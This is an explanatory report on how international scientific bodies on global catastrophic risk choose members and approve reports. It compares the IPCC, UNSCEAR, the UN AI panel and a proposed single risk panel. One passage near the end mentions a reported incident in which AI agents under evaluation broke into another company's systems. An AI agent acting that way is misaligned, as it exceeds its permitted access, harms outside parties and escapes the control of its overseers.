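# Choosing members and approving reports in international scientific bodies on global catastrophic risk

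## What are these bodies, and what has to be decided when one is designed?

An international scientific assessment body reviews existing research for governments and reports what scientists know, what they dispute and what remains uncertain. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988. Its assessments supplied the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement. Governments have since created others for biodiversity, for chemicals and waste, and in 2025 for artificial intelligence. Several of these bodies deal with dangers that could do severe harm worldwide.

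Such a body makes no rules. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly created in 1955, is a clear example. It evaluates the sources of ionising radiation, people's exposure to it and its effects, and regulatory bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings to set safety standards. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits this division of labour with preserving the committee's scientific authority for nearly seven decades. That is plausible, but it rests on a single case. The paper also lists drawbacks: UNSCEAR has to wait for others to act, and its mandate keeps it from weighing economic effects or policy options.

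An assessment body also does no research of its own, as an institute would. The IPCC doesn't take climate measurements, and its authors instead review the thousands of relevant papers published each year. PBMC's *Policy directed by science*, a text from Brazil's national climate panel, reports that some of them like to compare themselves to mapmakers, because they lay out the options and leave the choice to governments. Governments bargain over that choice at negotiating conferences, such as those under the UN climate convention, where they settle what each state will do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar division for AI, with separate organisations for building expert consensus, setting safety standards, doing safety research and spreading access to the technology.

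The line between assessment and negotiation is blurred, because in some of these bodies governments bargain over the wording of the scientific summary itself. The IPCC presents this as a strength, on the grounds that a government acknowledges the authority of a report's content by endorsing it. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a study of the IPCC, treats the arrangement as something to explain, and describes the institution as both scientific and governmental by nature, concerned with understanding the world and with governing it.

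### Which risks count

"Global catastrophic risk" has no settled definition. In its broad sense, which comes from a book by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, it means a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses as a rough threshold. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, traces how later authors raised that threshold. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set it at the death of a tenth of the world's population. In 2022, Kemp and colleagues set it at a quarter and added severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

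The choice of threshold changes which events qualify. Estimates of deaths from Covid-19 range from about 7 million to 20 million, so it may pass the 10 million threshold but falls far short of a tenth of humanity. Even the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, 100 million deaths, is only 5.4 per cent of the people then alive. The Black Death passes every threshold. Bressler and Alstott, who in 2023 proposed a single panel for all global catastrophic risks, use the term narrowly, to mean the global collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Most other authors call these existential risks and treat them as a subset of global catastrophic risks.

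The broad sense is more useful for comparing existing bodies, because hardly any of them has a mandate that fits the narrow one. The IPCC covers human-induced climate change of any severity. The UN's AI panel covers the opportunities of AI as well as the risks. Sundaram and Mani find that hazards are generally governed separately, and that the institutions in charge may not recognise that their subject could reach catastrophic scale.

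### Three kinds of body

What separates the existing bodies most sharply is who has the last word on the text.

Governments have final authority in the IPCC. Any country that belongs to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, and 195 governments do. Each sends delegates, who speak and vote for their government. The delegates of all member governments form the plenary, and the principles of the IPCC (2013) reserve major decisions for it. No conclusion of a working group is an official IPCC view until the plenary has accepted it. Between plenaries, a small group of elected officers called the bureau runs the work. Its members are not delegates, and the procedures of the IPCC (2011) let each of them bring a government representative to bureau sessions.

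Scientists write the IPCC's reports. Governments nominate many of these scientists, though the principles also allow the IPCC to invite experts "in their own right". Reports normally include a summary for policymakers, a short version that must be relevant to policy but neutral about it. The delegates approve this summary line by line and by consensus, which requires only that no member formally objects. The UN General Assembly also uses consensus when it adopts a resolution without a vote.

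The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025, according to its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has no plenary. It consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, meaning that they take no instructions from a government or an employer. The General Assembly appointed them for three years from 12 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs, who together act as its bureau. Governments can question the co-chairs at the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the Assembly gave itself no power to approve the panel's text. It also confined the panel to non-military AI,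 which leaves a large gap in the panel's coverage of catastrophic risk.

The International AI Safety Report goes a step further and gives ultimate responsibility to one person, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The series grew out of the AI Safety Summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its second edition, published in February 2026, sets out the arrangement at the front (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Under the chair's leadership, a writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the content. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even those of the chair. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two AI efforts are less independent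 of each other than their charters suggest.

### Five choices

The designers of such a body must decide who represents the states, who the scientists are, who approves the text and by what vote, how often the body meets and reports, and whether it makes decisions in person or remotely. The choices made in the three examples are as follows.

| | IPCC | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
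|---|---|---|---|
| Who represents states | Delegates of 195 governments | Nobody; states may nominate candidates | Advisers whom over 30 countries and organisations nominated |
| Who the scientists are | Authors and reviewers, many of them government nominees | 40 members in a personal capacity | The chair and a writing team of over 30 |
| Who approves the text | Governments, by consensus | The panel; its founding resolution sets no voting rule | The chair and writers, without a vote by governments |
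| How often it reports | In cycles of six to seven years | Yearly | January 2025 and February 2026 so far |
| In person or remotely | Plenaries in person, with some sessions online | Mostly online | No deciding session of governments; reviewers comment on drafts |

The choices constrain one another. If every government has a seat and any one of them can hold up a sentence, a yearly report becomes very hard to produce. If the chair makes the final decision, which countries nominated advisers matters much less, since no adviser can block anything. A body that meets online can meet more often, but it is unclear whether it can settle a contested text that way.

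Founders can also leave a choice open. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on a full set of operating principles for the AI panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. This means the co-chairs and vice-chairs must write the panel's rules of procedure as well as administer them, whereas in the IPCC the plenary writes the rules. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so this is a participant's account. Oweke reports that the developing countries wanted light government guidance for the panel and more say over nominations, while the richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it.

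### Credibility, legitimacy and timeliness

Both camps had a point, and a framework from research on environmental policy helps explain what each was defending. It is usually cited to *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003), but an earlier working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), defines its terms more fully. They argue that scientific information influences decisions only if its users find it sufficiently credible, legitimate and salient all at once. Information is credible if it is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is legitimate if the process that produced it was fair, which depends on who took part, who did not, and whether the producers considered the concerns of those affected. It is salient if it is relevant to the choices that decision-makers actually face and arrives at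 the right time.

Timeliness is thus only one part of salience. It is the part that voting rules and meeting schedules affect most directly, so it makes sense to single it out when comparing procedures, but doing so leaves out whether a report addresses questions its readers care about. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was intended for the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Those governments largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions the assessors had asked, not because it was late.

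Different audiences judge all three qualities differently. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries began to question why the process included so few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Peer review could not resolve that complaint, because the complaint was about fairness. Scientific reputation alone will not get a report accepted if enough governments think the process excluded them.

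Efforts to improve one quality often damage another. Involving governments in the drafting can make a report more relevant and legitimate, but it can also make the science look politically influenced. Separating the scientists from governments protects credibility but risks producing a report that no government asked for. Review takes time. According to Oweke, the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive checking of drafts, whereas the UN panel may issue short thematic briefs between its annual reports with less scrutiny. Some changes can improve several qualities at once, however, such as adding scientists from developing countries, which can supply missing knowledge and make the process fairer.

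The evidence for the framework comes from a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and comparative case studies of water management in the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. None of those cases tests a voting rule among states, and Cash and colleagues say they have not found a formula for the right balance. The framework is good for identifying what a design gives up, but it cannot show how much of one quality is worth giving up for more of another.

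A current dispute in the IPCC involves all three. The panel's seventh assessment consists mainly of three reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. Some governments want all three reports finished in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's periodic review of progress. Others want them spread over 2028 and 2029. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in terms that favour the slower schedule, notes that the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years. A report that misses the stocktake is much less useful to it. Rushing a report gives authors less time to check their work and governments with small staffs less time to read the drafts. Tying the timetable to a negotiation also invites the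 charge that politics is steering the science.

Governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 narrowed the choice to four timetables. All four would deliver the physical science report in April or May 2028, before the technical phase of the stocktake closes in June, and the other two reports in July 2028 or later. Even the fastest option would therefore give its supporters only part of what they want. The meeting ended without agreement, which Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) counts as the sixth failure in a row. Governments resumed the session online at the start of December. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), they agreed a budget for 2027, which keeps the work going, but postponed the decision on the timetable again.

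## How would a single panel for all global catastrophic risks work?

*The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023) proposed a panel that would cover every danger that could end civilisation, from supervolcanoes to AI. In the IPCC, one government can hold up a sentence or a timetable by objecting to it, but in this panel the other governments could outvote the objector. The panel's reports would also recommend policies, which the IPCC avoids.

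The proposal first appeared in the proceedings of a Stanford conference on existential risk. In February 2024 R. Daniel Bressler, an economist who studies the costs of climate change, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. The forum text, *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, contains detailed rules on elections, quotas, deadlines and votes, but it is still a sketch, and some of the rules are incomplete or contradict one another.

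### One panel for many risks

Like the IPCC, the panel would only review existing research, but it would cover far more kinds of risk and only the most extreme events. Bressler and Alstott define a global catastrophe so narrowly that almost nothing in the human past counts as one. They exclude the Second World War, which they estimate killed about 3 per cent of the world's population, and the Black Death, which they estimate killed about 13 per cent (some other estimates are higher), because civilisation survived both. Their one possible precedent is the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. Some studies suggest that only a few thousand people survived it, though the evidence is very uncertain.

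A risk must also be able to cause a catastrophe directly. A report could discuss poverty and inequality because they can cause instability, but they would not get reports of their own.

Within these limits, the panel would cover all global catastrophic risks, because Bressler and Alstott want governments to be able to compare risks and see how they interact. A report on climate change, for example, would assess whether warming could cause civilisation to collapse and whether it makes other catastrophes more likely or more damaging. Every report on a specific risk would follow the same outline so that risks could be compared. It would describe the causes, estimate the severity, scope, timing and likelihood of direct and indirect effects, and discuss ways to avoid or limit the danger.

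A common outline would not make reports on different risks fully comparable. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike from craters and surveys of the sky, but there is no record of past events from which to estimate the chance that AI or an engineered virus ends civilisation. Likelihoods under the same heading in two reports can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust. Bressler and Alstott recognise part of this problem. They ask report authors to state uncertainty in a form that readers can compare across reports, and they suggest giving questions of method to a separate working group (a division of the panel that oversees a set of related reports).

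In their illustration, one working group would handle specific risks: nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI, climate change, biodiversity loss, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The other would handle questions common to all of them, such as how to forecast rare events, how failures spread through connected systems, and how to weigh costs and benefits across generations.

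Authors would report where experts agree, where they disagree and what nobody knows, without having to find a consensus. They would also include unlikely outcomes severe enough to deserve a government's attention.

### Who would run it

Governments would appoint the delegates, and the delegates would elect the people who manage the panel's work.

| Organ | Members | Who chooses them | Quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
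| Delegates Assembly | One delegate for each participating country | Each government | None |
| Executive Board | A chair and three vice-chairs | The Assembly | At least one vice-chair from a developed and one from a developing economy; each vice-chair from a different discipline |
| Working Group Board | Five people for each working group | The Assembly | At least two from developed and two from developing economies; at least three disciplines |
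| Task Force | Two team leads and the authors of one report | The Working Group Board picks the leads, who pick the authors with its consent | One lead from a developed and one from a developing economy; for reports on specific risks, one natural scientist or technical expert and one social scientist |
| Review Team | A Chief Review Editor and a Review Monitor for each report | The Executive Board appoints the editor, who appoints the monitors | None |

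The Assembly corresponds to the IPCC's plenary. Its delegates would represent their countries diplomatically and scientifically. They would hold a large in-person meeting every five years to elect officers and settle the panel's plans. They would also hold a shorter meeting each year and vote remotely between meetings. The Executive Board would run the panel from day to day and create the working groups, subject to the Assembly's approval. Each Working Group Board would choose its own chair, who would have administrative duties but no extra vote.

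The quotas set minimums but do not guarantee balance. A Working Group Board has one free seat after the four reserved ones, so neither developed nor developing economies can hold more than three of the five. The Executive Board's quota covers only two of four seats, so three of its members, including the chair, could come from developed economies. Bressler and Alstott do not define "developed" or "developing", so governments would have to agree on how to classify a country like China before they could fill the seats. No quota applies below the two team leads. Report authors would be volunteers, mostly from universities, industry and government, and the proposal has no rule on conflicts of interest.

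Each working group would have five to ten full-time staff to support its authors, paid for by the developed economies with seats on that group's board. Under the quotas, that would be two or three governments per group. This arrangement gives governments that don't want to pay a reason to keep their nationals from standing for election, and it gives those that do pay some influence over the staff who help write the reports. The proposal doesn't say what would happen if a government stopped paying halfway through. Bressler and Alstott give no budget for the panel, but they cite the IPCC's, roughly 4.5 million dollars a year, as a sign that the cost would be small.

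The proposal's Review Team is meant to be independent, and it probably would be in the normal course of a report. But serious disputes between authors and reviewers would go to the Working Group Board, which would have chosen the report's leads. Sending those disputes to an outside arbiter would be safer.

### A report from topic to publication

Suppose the board for specific risks wants a report on supervolcanoes. It sends the topic to the delegates, who have one month to vote yes or no. The panel ignores late votes, and the work goes ahead if 90 per cent approve. This topic would probably pass. A report on nuclear weapons would face the same vote before anyone started writing it, so governments that feared its conclusions could try to prevent it from being written.

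The board then names two leads, say a volcanologist from Indonesia and an economist from Canada, who recruit the other authors. This Task Force has about a year to draft the findings, with funds for two to four in-person meetings. Outside experts then review the draft. The Task Force may suggest reviewers, but the Review Monitor chooses them and passes on their comments without names. The authors must respond to the comments, and the monitor makes sure they do. This review takes several months. The panel would eventually publish all the comments, unsigned, along with a list of the reviewers.

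The authors prepare a second draft, bringing in new colleagues if the reviewers found gaps. Meanwhile, the two leads write the summaries. The technical summary is for readers with scientific training. The summary for policymakers is in plain language and contains the recommendations. Any author can propose a recommendation, and the leads decide which to keep. They may recommend measures that no country has tried, although Bressler and Alstott want them to rely on earlier research where they can.

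Delegates now see the text for the first time and have two months to comment. During this time, the expert reviewers look at the text again, mainly at the new material. The authors must consider delegates' comments but don't have to answer them, so governments have less influence over the text at this stage than reviewers do. Delegates also cast a trial vote on each recommendation, and the authors learn the result. If only 68 per cent support a plan to stockpile food, for example, the leads know that it will fail unless they rewrite it.

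After the last changes, the delegates vote on whether to endorse the report. They vote once on whether the findings as a whole give a fair account of current knowledge, which a delegate can accept while disliking the conclusions. They vote on the technical summary section by section and on the summary for policymakers line by line. Each vote needs 90 per cent support to pass.

The stated periods add up to at least a year and a half. Bressler and Alstott set no deadlines for recruiting the authors, writing the second draft or holding the final vote, all of which would add time, so two years is a reasonable guess. That is far quicker than an IPCC cycle, though a single report on one danger also involves far less work.

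Every five years, each Working Group Board would combine its group's reports into a longer-term summary, again with a technical part and a part for policymakers. The Board would start drafting three years into the cycle. Delegates would have two months to comment and would vote by section and by line at the fourth annual meeting, with the same 90 per cent threshold. The summary is supposed to cover all five years, but a report that a Task Force finished in the fifth year would come too late to be included.

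Bressler and Alstott expect these summaries to be the panel's most widely read documents, but they would not send them to outside experts because experts have already reviewed the underlying reports. This is probably the weakest step in the design. The main argument for having one panel was that it could compare risks, and a summary that covers pandemics, AI and volcanoes together invites judgements about which is worst and how one might set off another. A reviewer who has checked only one of the underlying reports has not checked those judgements.

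### Where the rules do not fit together

Bressler and Alstott say in their introduction that scientific findings will have "a lower bar for endorsement" than policy recommendations, which require 90 per cent. But their detailed rules also require 90 per cent for findings. The two procedures differ only in how much text the delegates vote on at once.

The amount of text put to each vote does make some difference. A delegate who dislikes one paragraph of the findings can only oppose it by rejecting the whole text, and many would let it pass. In a line-by-line vote, the same delegate can oppose a single sentence and endorse everything else. Suppose a summary has 100 lines, and each has a 99 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 pass is only about 37 per cent. Real votes would not be independent, since the same governments would tend to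 object to related lines, but the full summary would clearly still be less likely to survive than any single line. Findings put to a single vote may thus be easier to pass in practice, but losing that vote is much worse than losing a line because it wastes a year or more of work. If Bressler and Alstott wanted a lower bar in the ordinary sense, they needed to specify a lower voting threshold.

A second gap is how to count delegates who do not vote on the final endorsement. For the choice of topic, the rules state that silence counts neither for nor against. Endorsement requires 90 per cent "from Delegates", which could mean all of them or only those who reply. If it means all, slightly more than a tenth of the members could block a report by not replying. If it means only those who reply, a handful could approve one, because there is no quorum. Many governments have small staffs and would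 receive a steady flow of texts on unrelated subjects, so low turnout is likely and the panel would need a rule for it from the start.

A line that fails is dropped from the five-yearly summaries, but it is unclear what happens in ordinary reports. Bressler and Alstott write that each line must receive 90 per cent "to be finalized as an IPGCR publication", which a hostile government could read to mean that one failed line blocks the whole report. It is more plausible that only the failed line is dropped. Even so, dropping a line from a summary can remove the sentence that gives the next one its meaning, and the authors have no later stage at which to repair the text. When delegates vote yes or no remotely, they also cannot propose compromise wording.

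Elections have no stated threshold, and neither does the Assembly's vote on the panel's plans and procedures. The delegates would also elect the first Executive Board without any procedures, because the board drafts them only after it is elected.

Most of these gaps are easy to fill. A more serious problem is the tension between the panel's scientific aim and its voting rule. Scientists on the panel would be free to disagree, but nine in ten governments would have to accept each line describing their disagreement to policymakers.

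### Would the panel politicise the risks?

The first commenter under the forum post also worried that a panel resembling the IPCC might make nuclear war, pandemics or AI as divisive as climate change. The IPCC developed when governments were keen on cooperation and on scientific advice about the environment, but the commenter thought it had still failed to change the course of climate policy. Rivalry between states and populist hostility to international institutions have since increased. The commenter thought that efforts led by individual countries would be safer.

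Bressler answered that national and international efforts support each other. The United States produces its own National Climate Assessment, and many of its scientists also work on IPCC reports. An international panel might likewise encourage countries to start national studies of catastrophic risk. Bressler also did not think that the IPCC had contributed materially to polarising climate politics. If anything, Bressler thought, it had reduced polarisation by establishing basic facts that opponents of climate action now find hard to dispute. Bressler had noticed that some opponents go out of their way to endorse the IPCC's main findings to avoid seeming unreasonable.

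The commenter replied that the objection was to what such a body represents, regardless of what it does. The commenter argued that populists can attack any demand that rests on the authority of international experts, and that demands such as limits on AI development need broad public support. Bressler accepted that this could happen in principle but did not think it had happened with the IPCC. Another participant pointed to IPBES, a similar intergovernmental platform on biodiversity that governments set up in 2012, and said nobody had credibly accused it of polarising its subject. The reply was that hardly anyone in the United States cares about biodiversity as a national issue, so there was nothing to polarise.

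The retort is good, and it leaves the IPCC as the only relevant case in the exchange. Both sides offered only impressions of it. To judge the IPCC's effect, we would need to know how climate politics would have gone without it, and even then, the commenter's claim is about a new panel facing less favorable public opinion. The objection is strongest for AI and pandemics, which many voters already care about, and weak for supervolcanoes.

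Perhaps more importantly, Bressler conceded in the same thread that IPCC reports tend to be more cautious than the American assessment because every member country has to sign off on them, and that the new panel's findings might be cautious for the same reason. Bressler saw a benefit in this, since cautious findings would show which policies the whole world could accept. But caution about the worst outcomes is a serious defect in a panel on the collapse of civilisation, because those outcomes are its subject. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports a related complaint from participants in a recent workshop on AI risk, who noted that the IPCC's consensus rule had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk, and that its reports had understated the pace of warming relative to the upper range of the models. They expected similar pressure on any equivalent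 body for AI, given the commercial and geopolitical stakes.

The 90 per cent rule would help against a lone government that wanted to tone down a finding, but much less against a group of allies with a common interest. Such a group is easy to imagine for nuclear weapons or AI. Authors who know the result of the trial vote also have a strong incentive to soften a recommendation before the final one, so some of the pressure would not be visible in the voting record.

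### Has anyone taken it up?

The panel does not exist. When a doctoral student asked on the forum how to get involved, Bressler replied that it was only a proposal and that, to Bressler's knowledge, nobody was working to implement it. No government or UN body appears to have adopted the proposal since. Futuribles, a French centre for the study of the future, mentioned it in one line of a notice about the conference proceedings.

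Bressler and Alstott wrote that founding a single panel "seems achievable". The UN General Assembly would create it by resolution as one of the Assembly's subsidiary organs. They pointed out that the Assembly passes most resolutions without a vote, including the one that endorsed the IPCC in 1988, and that every country would benefit from a lower risk of global catastrophe.

Governments may not agree even when they face a shared danger. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports that governments were due to approve a declaration on preventing pandemics by consensus on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few others objected. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel opposed and two countries abstaining. A founding resolution could pass in the same way, so Bressler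 and Alstott may well be right that it is achievable. But a panel, unlike a declaration, needs money and members. If the United States stayed out, the panel would lose the largest of the developed economies that are supposed to pay for its staff.

The Assembly has created a panel for only one risk, AI. That panel doesn't need governments to approve its text, and it has already shown how quickly such a body can work. On 21 September 2026, it announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The brief examines an incident from that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under Bressler and Alstott's rules, the vote on whether to study the incident could have taken a month, and the report would have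 followed around 2028. To publish this quickly, the AI panel released the brief as an advance, unedited version. The brief still did much of what Bressler and Alstott ask of their authors. It separated what the incident shows from what more capable systems might do, and it did not treat uncertainty about severe outcomes as reassuring.

Planning for antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them, has also focused on a dedicated panel. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025) advises the panel's designers to involve both the people who produce the relevant knowledge and those who will have to act on it, from the design stage. In Bressler and Alstott's founding steps, by contrast, governments begin alone, and scientists join only when the Assembly elects them to the boards.

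The closest thing the UN system has to a single panel for all catastrophic risks is Sundaram and Mani's review for its disaster-risk office, UNDRR. The review followed a briefing note on hazards that could become catastrophic or existential. Invited experts wrote both documents, without a standing membership, delegates or a vote.

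## Who represents each country, and does every country need a seat?

Bressler and Alstott would give each participating country one delegate. Among existing bodies, the IPCC and IPBES (the biodiversity platform) give every member government a seat in the plenary. UNSCEAR and the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have seats for only a few dozen states. In other bodies, governments propose experts but take no seats.

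### Seats for every state, for some, or for none

The IPCC's report procedures (2013) count every country entitled to take part as a member, so countries do not apply to join. IPBES is a stand-alone organisation, so a government has to decide to join, as four did at its plenary in 2024. Otherwise, governments do much the same work in both bodies, according to Carlson, Trisos and colleagues in *Pathways to an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics*. They agree on the scope of each report, nominate most of its authors, comment on the drafts and approve the summaries.

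The UN General Assembly set up UNSCEAR in 1955 with only 15 member states and asked each to name one scientist as its representative, with alternates and consultants as needed. Other states wanted to join, and the Assembly enlarged the committee to 20 members in 1973, 21 in 1986, 27 in 2011 and 31 in 2021. States outside the committee have some influence through their vote on the Assembly's yearly resolution about its work, but they do not help settle the text of its reports.

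The seating rule of the IAEA's Board is a useful model for deciding which states to include, although the Board is an executive body and does not assess science. It has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13, choosing the states most advanced in nuclear technology worldwide and in their own regions. The agency's full membership elects the other 22 so that every region has a share of the seats. As a result, the countries whose cooperation matters most almost always have a seat. Under the same rule, a panel on engineered viruses or AI would reserve seats for the countries leading development, which also have the most to lose from an unwelcome finding.

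The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has no seats for governments. Governments nominate candidates, and the organisation's Director-General picks 25 of them for their expertise and geographical spread. Members serve in a personal capacity, which means they may not take instructions from their governments. Speakers at a meeting described by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, said this helped to keep the board independent. However, UNIDIR's *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (2023) cites doctoral research which found that some members had kept or developed very close relationships with their national delegations, which the personal-capacity rule cannot prevent.

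This arrangement also requires someone whom governments trust to choose among the nominees. At the OPCW, the Director-General does this. Some treaties have no comparable official, which is one reason the dispute over biological weapons described below has been hard to settle.

### Diplomats, officials and scientists

Under IPCC procedures, each member government chooses its own national focal point, an official or office that links it to the panel. The focal point receives the drafts, collects the government's comments and forwards its nominations of authors. Most focal points work in environment ministries, climate departments or meteorological offices, according to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, which draws on more than 40 interviews, a survey of authors and observation of IPCC sessions.

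Where the focal point works affects what a country gets out of its membership. Commenting on a report about cutting emissions requires help from the ministries for energy, transport and finance, and a meteorologist serving as focal point may lack the authority to ask for it. Some focal points have staff and hold seminars across government, while others work alone. An early IPCC study found that only half of developing countries' focal points nominated any authors for the fourth assessment, compared with over 90 per cent in developed countries. Scientists in developing countries have complained that their focal points did not know the relevant experts or gave politics more weight than scientific qualifications.

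The diplomatic and scientific jobs that Bressler and Alstott give to each delegate can conflict. A diplomat follows instructions and looks for wording that everyone can accept, while a scientist is supposed to follow the evidence. The word "consensus" also means different things to them. CBW Events' *Scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2025) points out that academics can use it for broad agreement and not just for the absence of objections. Suppose another government proposes replacing "likely" with "possible" in a sentence about crop failure. A delegate with both jobs has to judge whether the new word is accurate and whether their own government wants it. If the answers differ, the delegate will probably side with the government, since it appointed them.

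For about seventy years, governments have appointed scientists as their representatives to UNSCEAR, so the same person serves as both scientist and national representative. But the committee leaves safety standards and policy to others, so its members have less reason to defend a national position. Delegates to Bressler and Alstott's panel would vote on policy recommendations, so they would face far more conflict between the two roles. Sending both a diplomat and a scientist would help, but it would cost twice as much.

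Sending only diplomats also has drawbacks. In February 2026, governments debated how to keep the experts on a planned biological weapons panel independent. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that it was clear that many of the delegates who spoke had no direct experience of how science advice works.

### How many countries take part

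*Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* reports that only about 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend a typical plenary, and that research has consistently found that around 40 take an active part in decisions and in approving reports. Those 40 are about a fifth of the membership, and not many more than the 35 states on the IAEA's Board or the 31 in UNSCEAR. In practice, a universal plenary can resemble a limited one, except that money and staff determine who is active instead of an election.

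The figure of 40 needs careful interpretation. A delegation may be silent because it is satisfied, because it has agreed that a neighbour will speak for it, or because it can't follow the discussion. *Government participation in virtual negotiations* (Bayer et al., 2024) compares the size of delegations at sessions that approved IPCC summaries and examines engagement separately, since a government can attend "on paper only". A count of registered delegates would make the IPCC look more inclusive than it is.

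Paying for travel solves only part of the problem. The IPCC's Trust Fund, which relies on voluntary contributions from governments and international organisations, pays for delegates and experts from developing countries and from economies in transition, mainly former communist states. But approval sessions often overrun, and some delegates it pays for have had to leave before the end, so they can miss the hours when governments settle the most contested sentences. The IPCC has also tried to help through measures such as briefings and mentoring before plenaries. Delegates from developing countries who accompany bureau members to their meetings also see the work early.

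Some small governments have too few diplomats to follow all the talks on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, notes that several delegations had just one person available most of the time in August 2026. That week the chair set up seven groups to settle the remaining issues, and five of them were active on the same day. Some smaller delegations said privately that they could not follow everything. Six donors (Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the UK and the EU) paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend. A year earlier, the number of delegates in the room had dropped because many had to help colleagues in negotiations on plastics.

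The best argument for giving every country a seat, even if most seats go unused, is that a government can start taking part when a subject begins to matter to it. When developing countries disagreed over the IPCC's first report, its chairman at the time answered a critic by asking, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" Many developing countries have no national climate assessment and rely on the IPCC's, so the governments least active in the plenary may be the ones that need its reports most. Reviewing a draft also teaches officials what is in it. A body with limited membership would have to replace that, perhaps by sending drafts to every government for comment.

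The argument is weaker for decisions. Consensus protects a government only if somebody is there to object. A country that sends one official to a session that splits into five parallel groups has a formal veto but very little chance to use it, while a well-staffed delegation can object in every group. A small state might have more influence by sharing one properly funded regional seat than by holding its own seat and being unable to staff it. I have found no body that has tried both arrangements in a way that would test this.

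### The dispute over biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no scientific body of its own. Argentina proposed regular evaluations of science and technology in 1980, and the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts in 1986. Russia complained in a 2016 working paper for the convention's Eighth Review Conference that existing arrangements left only about 4.5 hours a year for reviewing new science. Most governments that have taken a position want some kind of review mechanism, but they have disagreed for decades about who should sit on it.

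| Design | Who proposed it | Members | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Russia, 2016 | 20 experts for five years | The treaty's three regional groups |
| Limited | Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, 2019 | 21 experts for five years | Each regional group nominates seven; the member states appoint them |
| Open | The United States, the UK, and Finland, Norway and Sweden jointly, 2016 | Experts from any member state | Each state; the United States suggested one or two apiece |
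| Hybrid | The chair of the current talks, 2024 | A group open to all states and a committee of 25 experts | Under negotiation |

Sweden appears on both sides, so these positions were not fixed. When UNIDIR surveyed member states before the treaty's 2022 review conference, 23 of the 41 that answered the question preferred limited participation and 12 preferred some form of open participation. Both the Western and the non-aligned groups were divided. The survey was voluntary and fewer than a quarter of member states replied, so it is better evidence of the range of views than of how widely each was held.

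A small committee is cheaper and easier to manage, and its members have time to learn how the treaty works. But 20 or 25 people cannot cover all of biology, so they would need guest speakers or temporary working groups. An open body can draw on many more specialists, and some governments regard the right to attend as a matter of principle. But the body can become less scientific, because governments send whomever they like. Open nomination probably suits countries with many biologists and the money to fly them to Geneva.

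Regional seats are also a problem because the treaty's three groups, Western, Eastern and non-aligned, date from the Cold War and differ greatly in size. Giving each group seven seats would leave non-aligned countries with far fewer seats per state. Russia, whose own plan relied on these groups, has since declared itself a "Group of One". Many delegations would prefer the UN's five regional groups.

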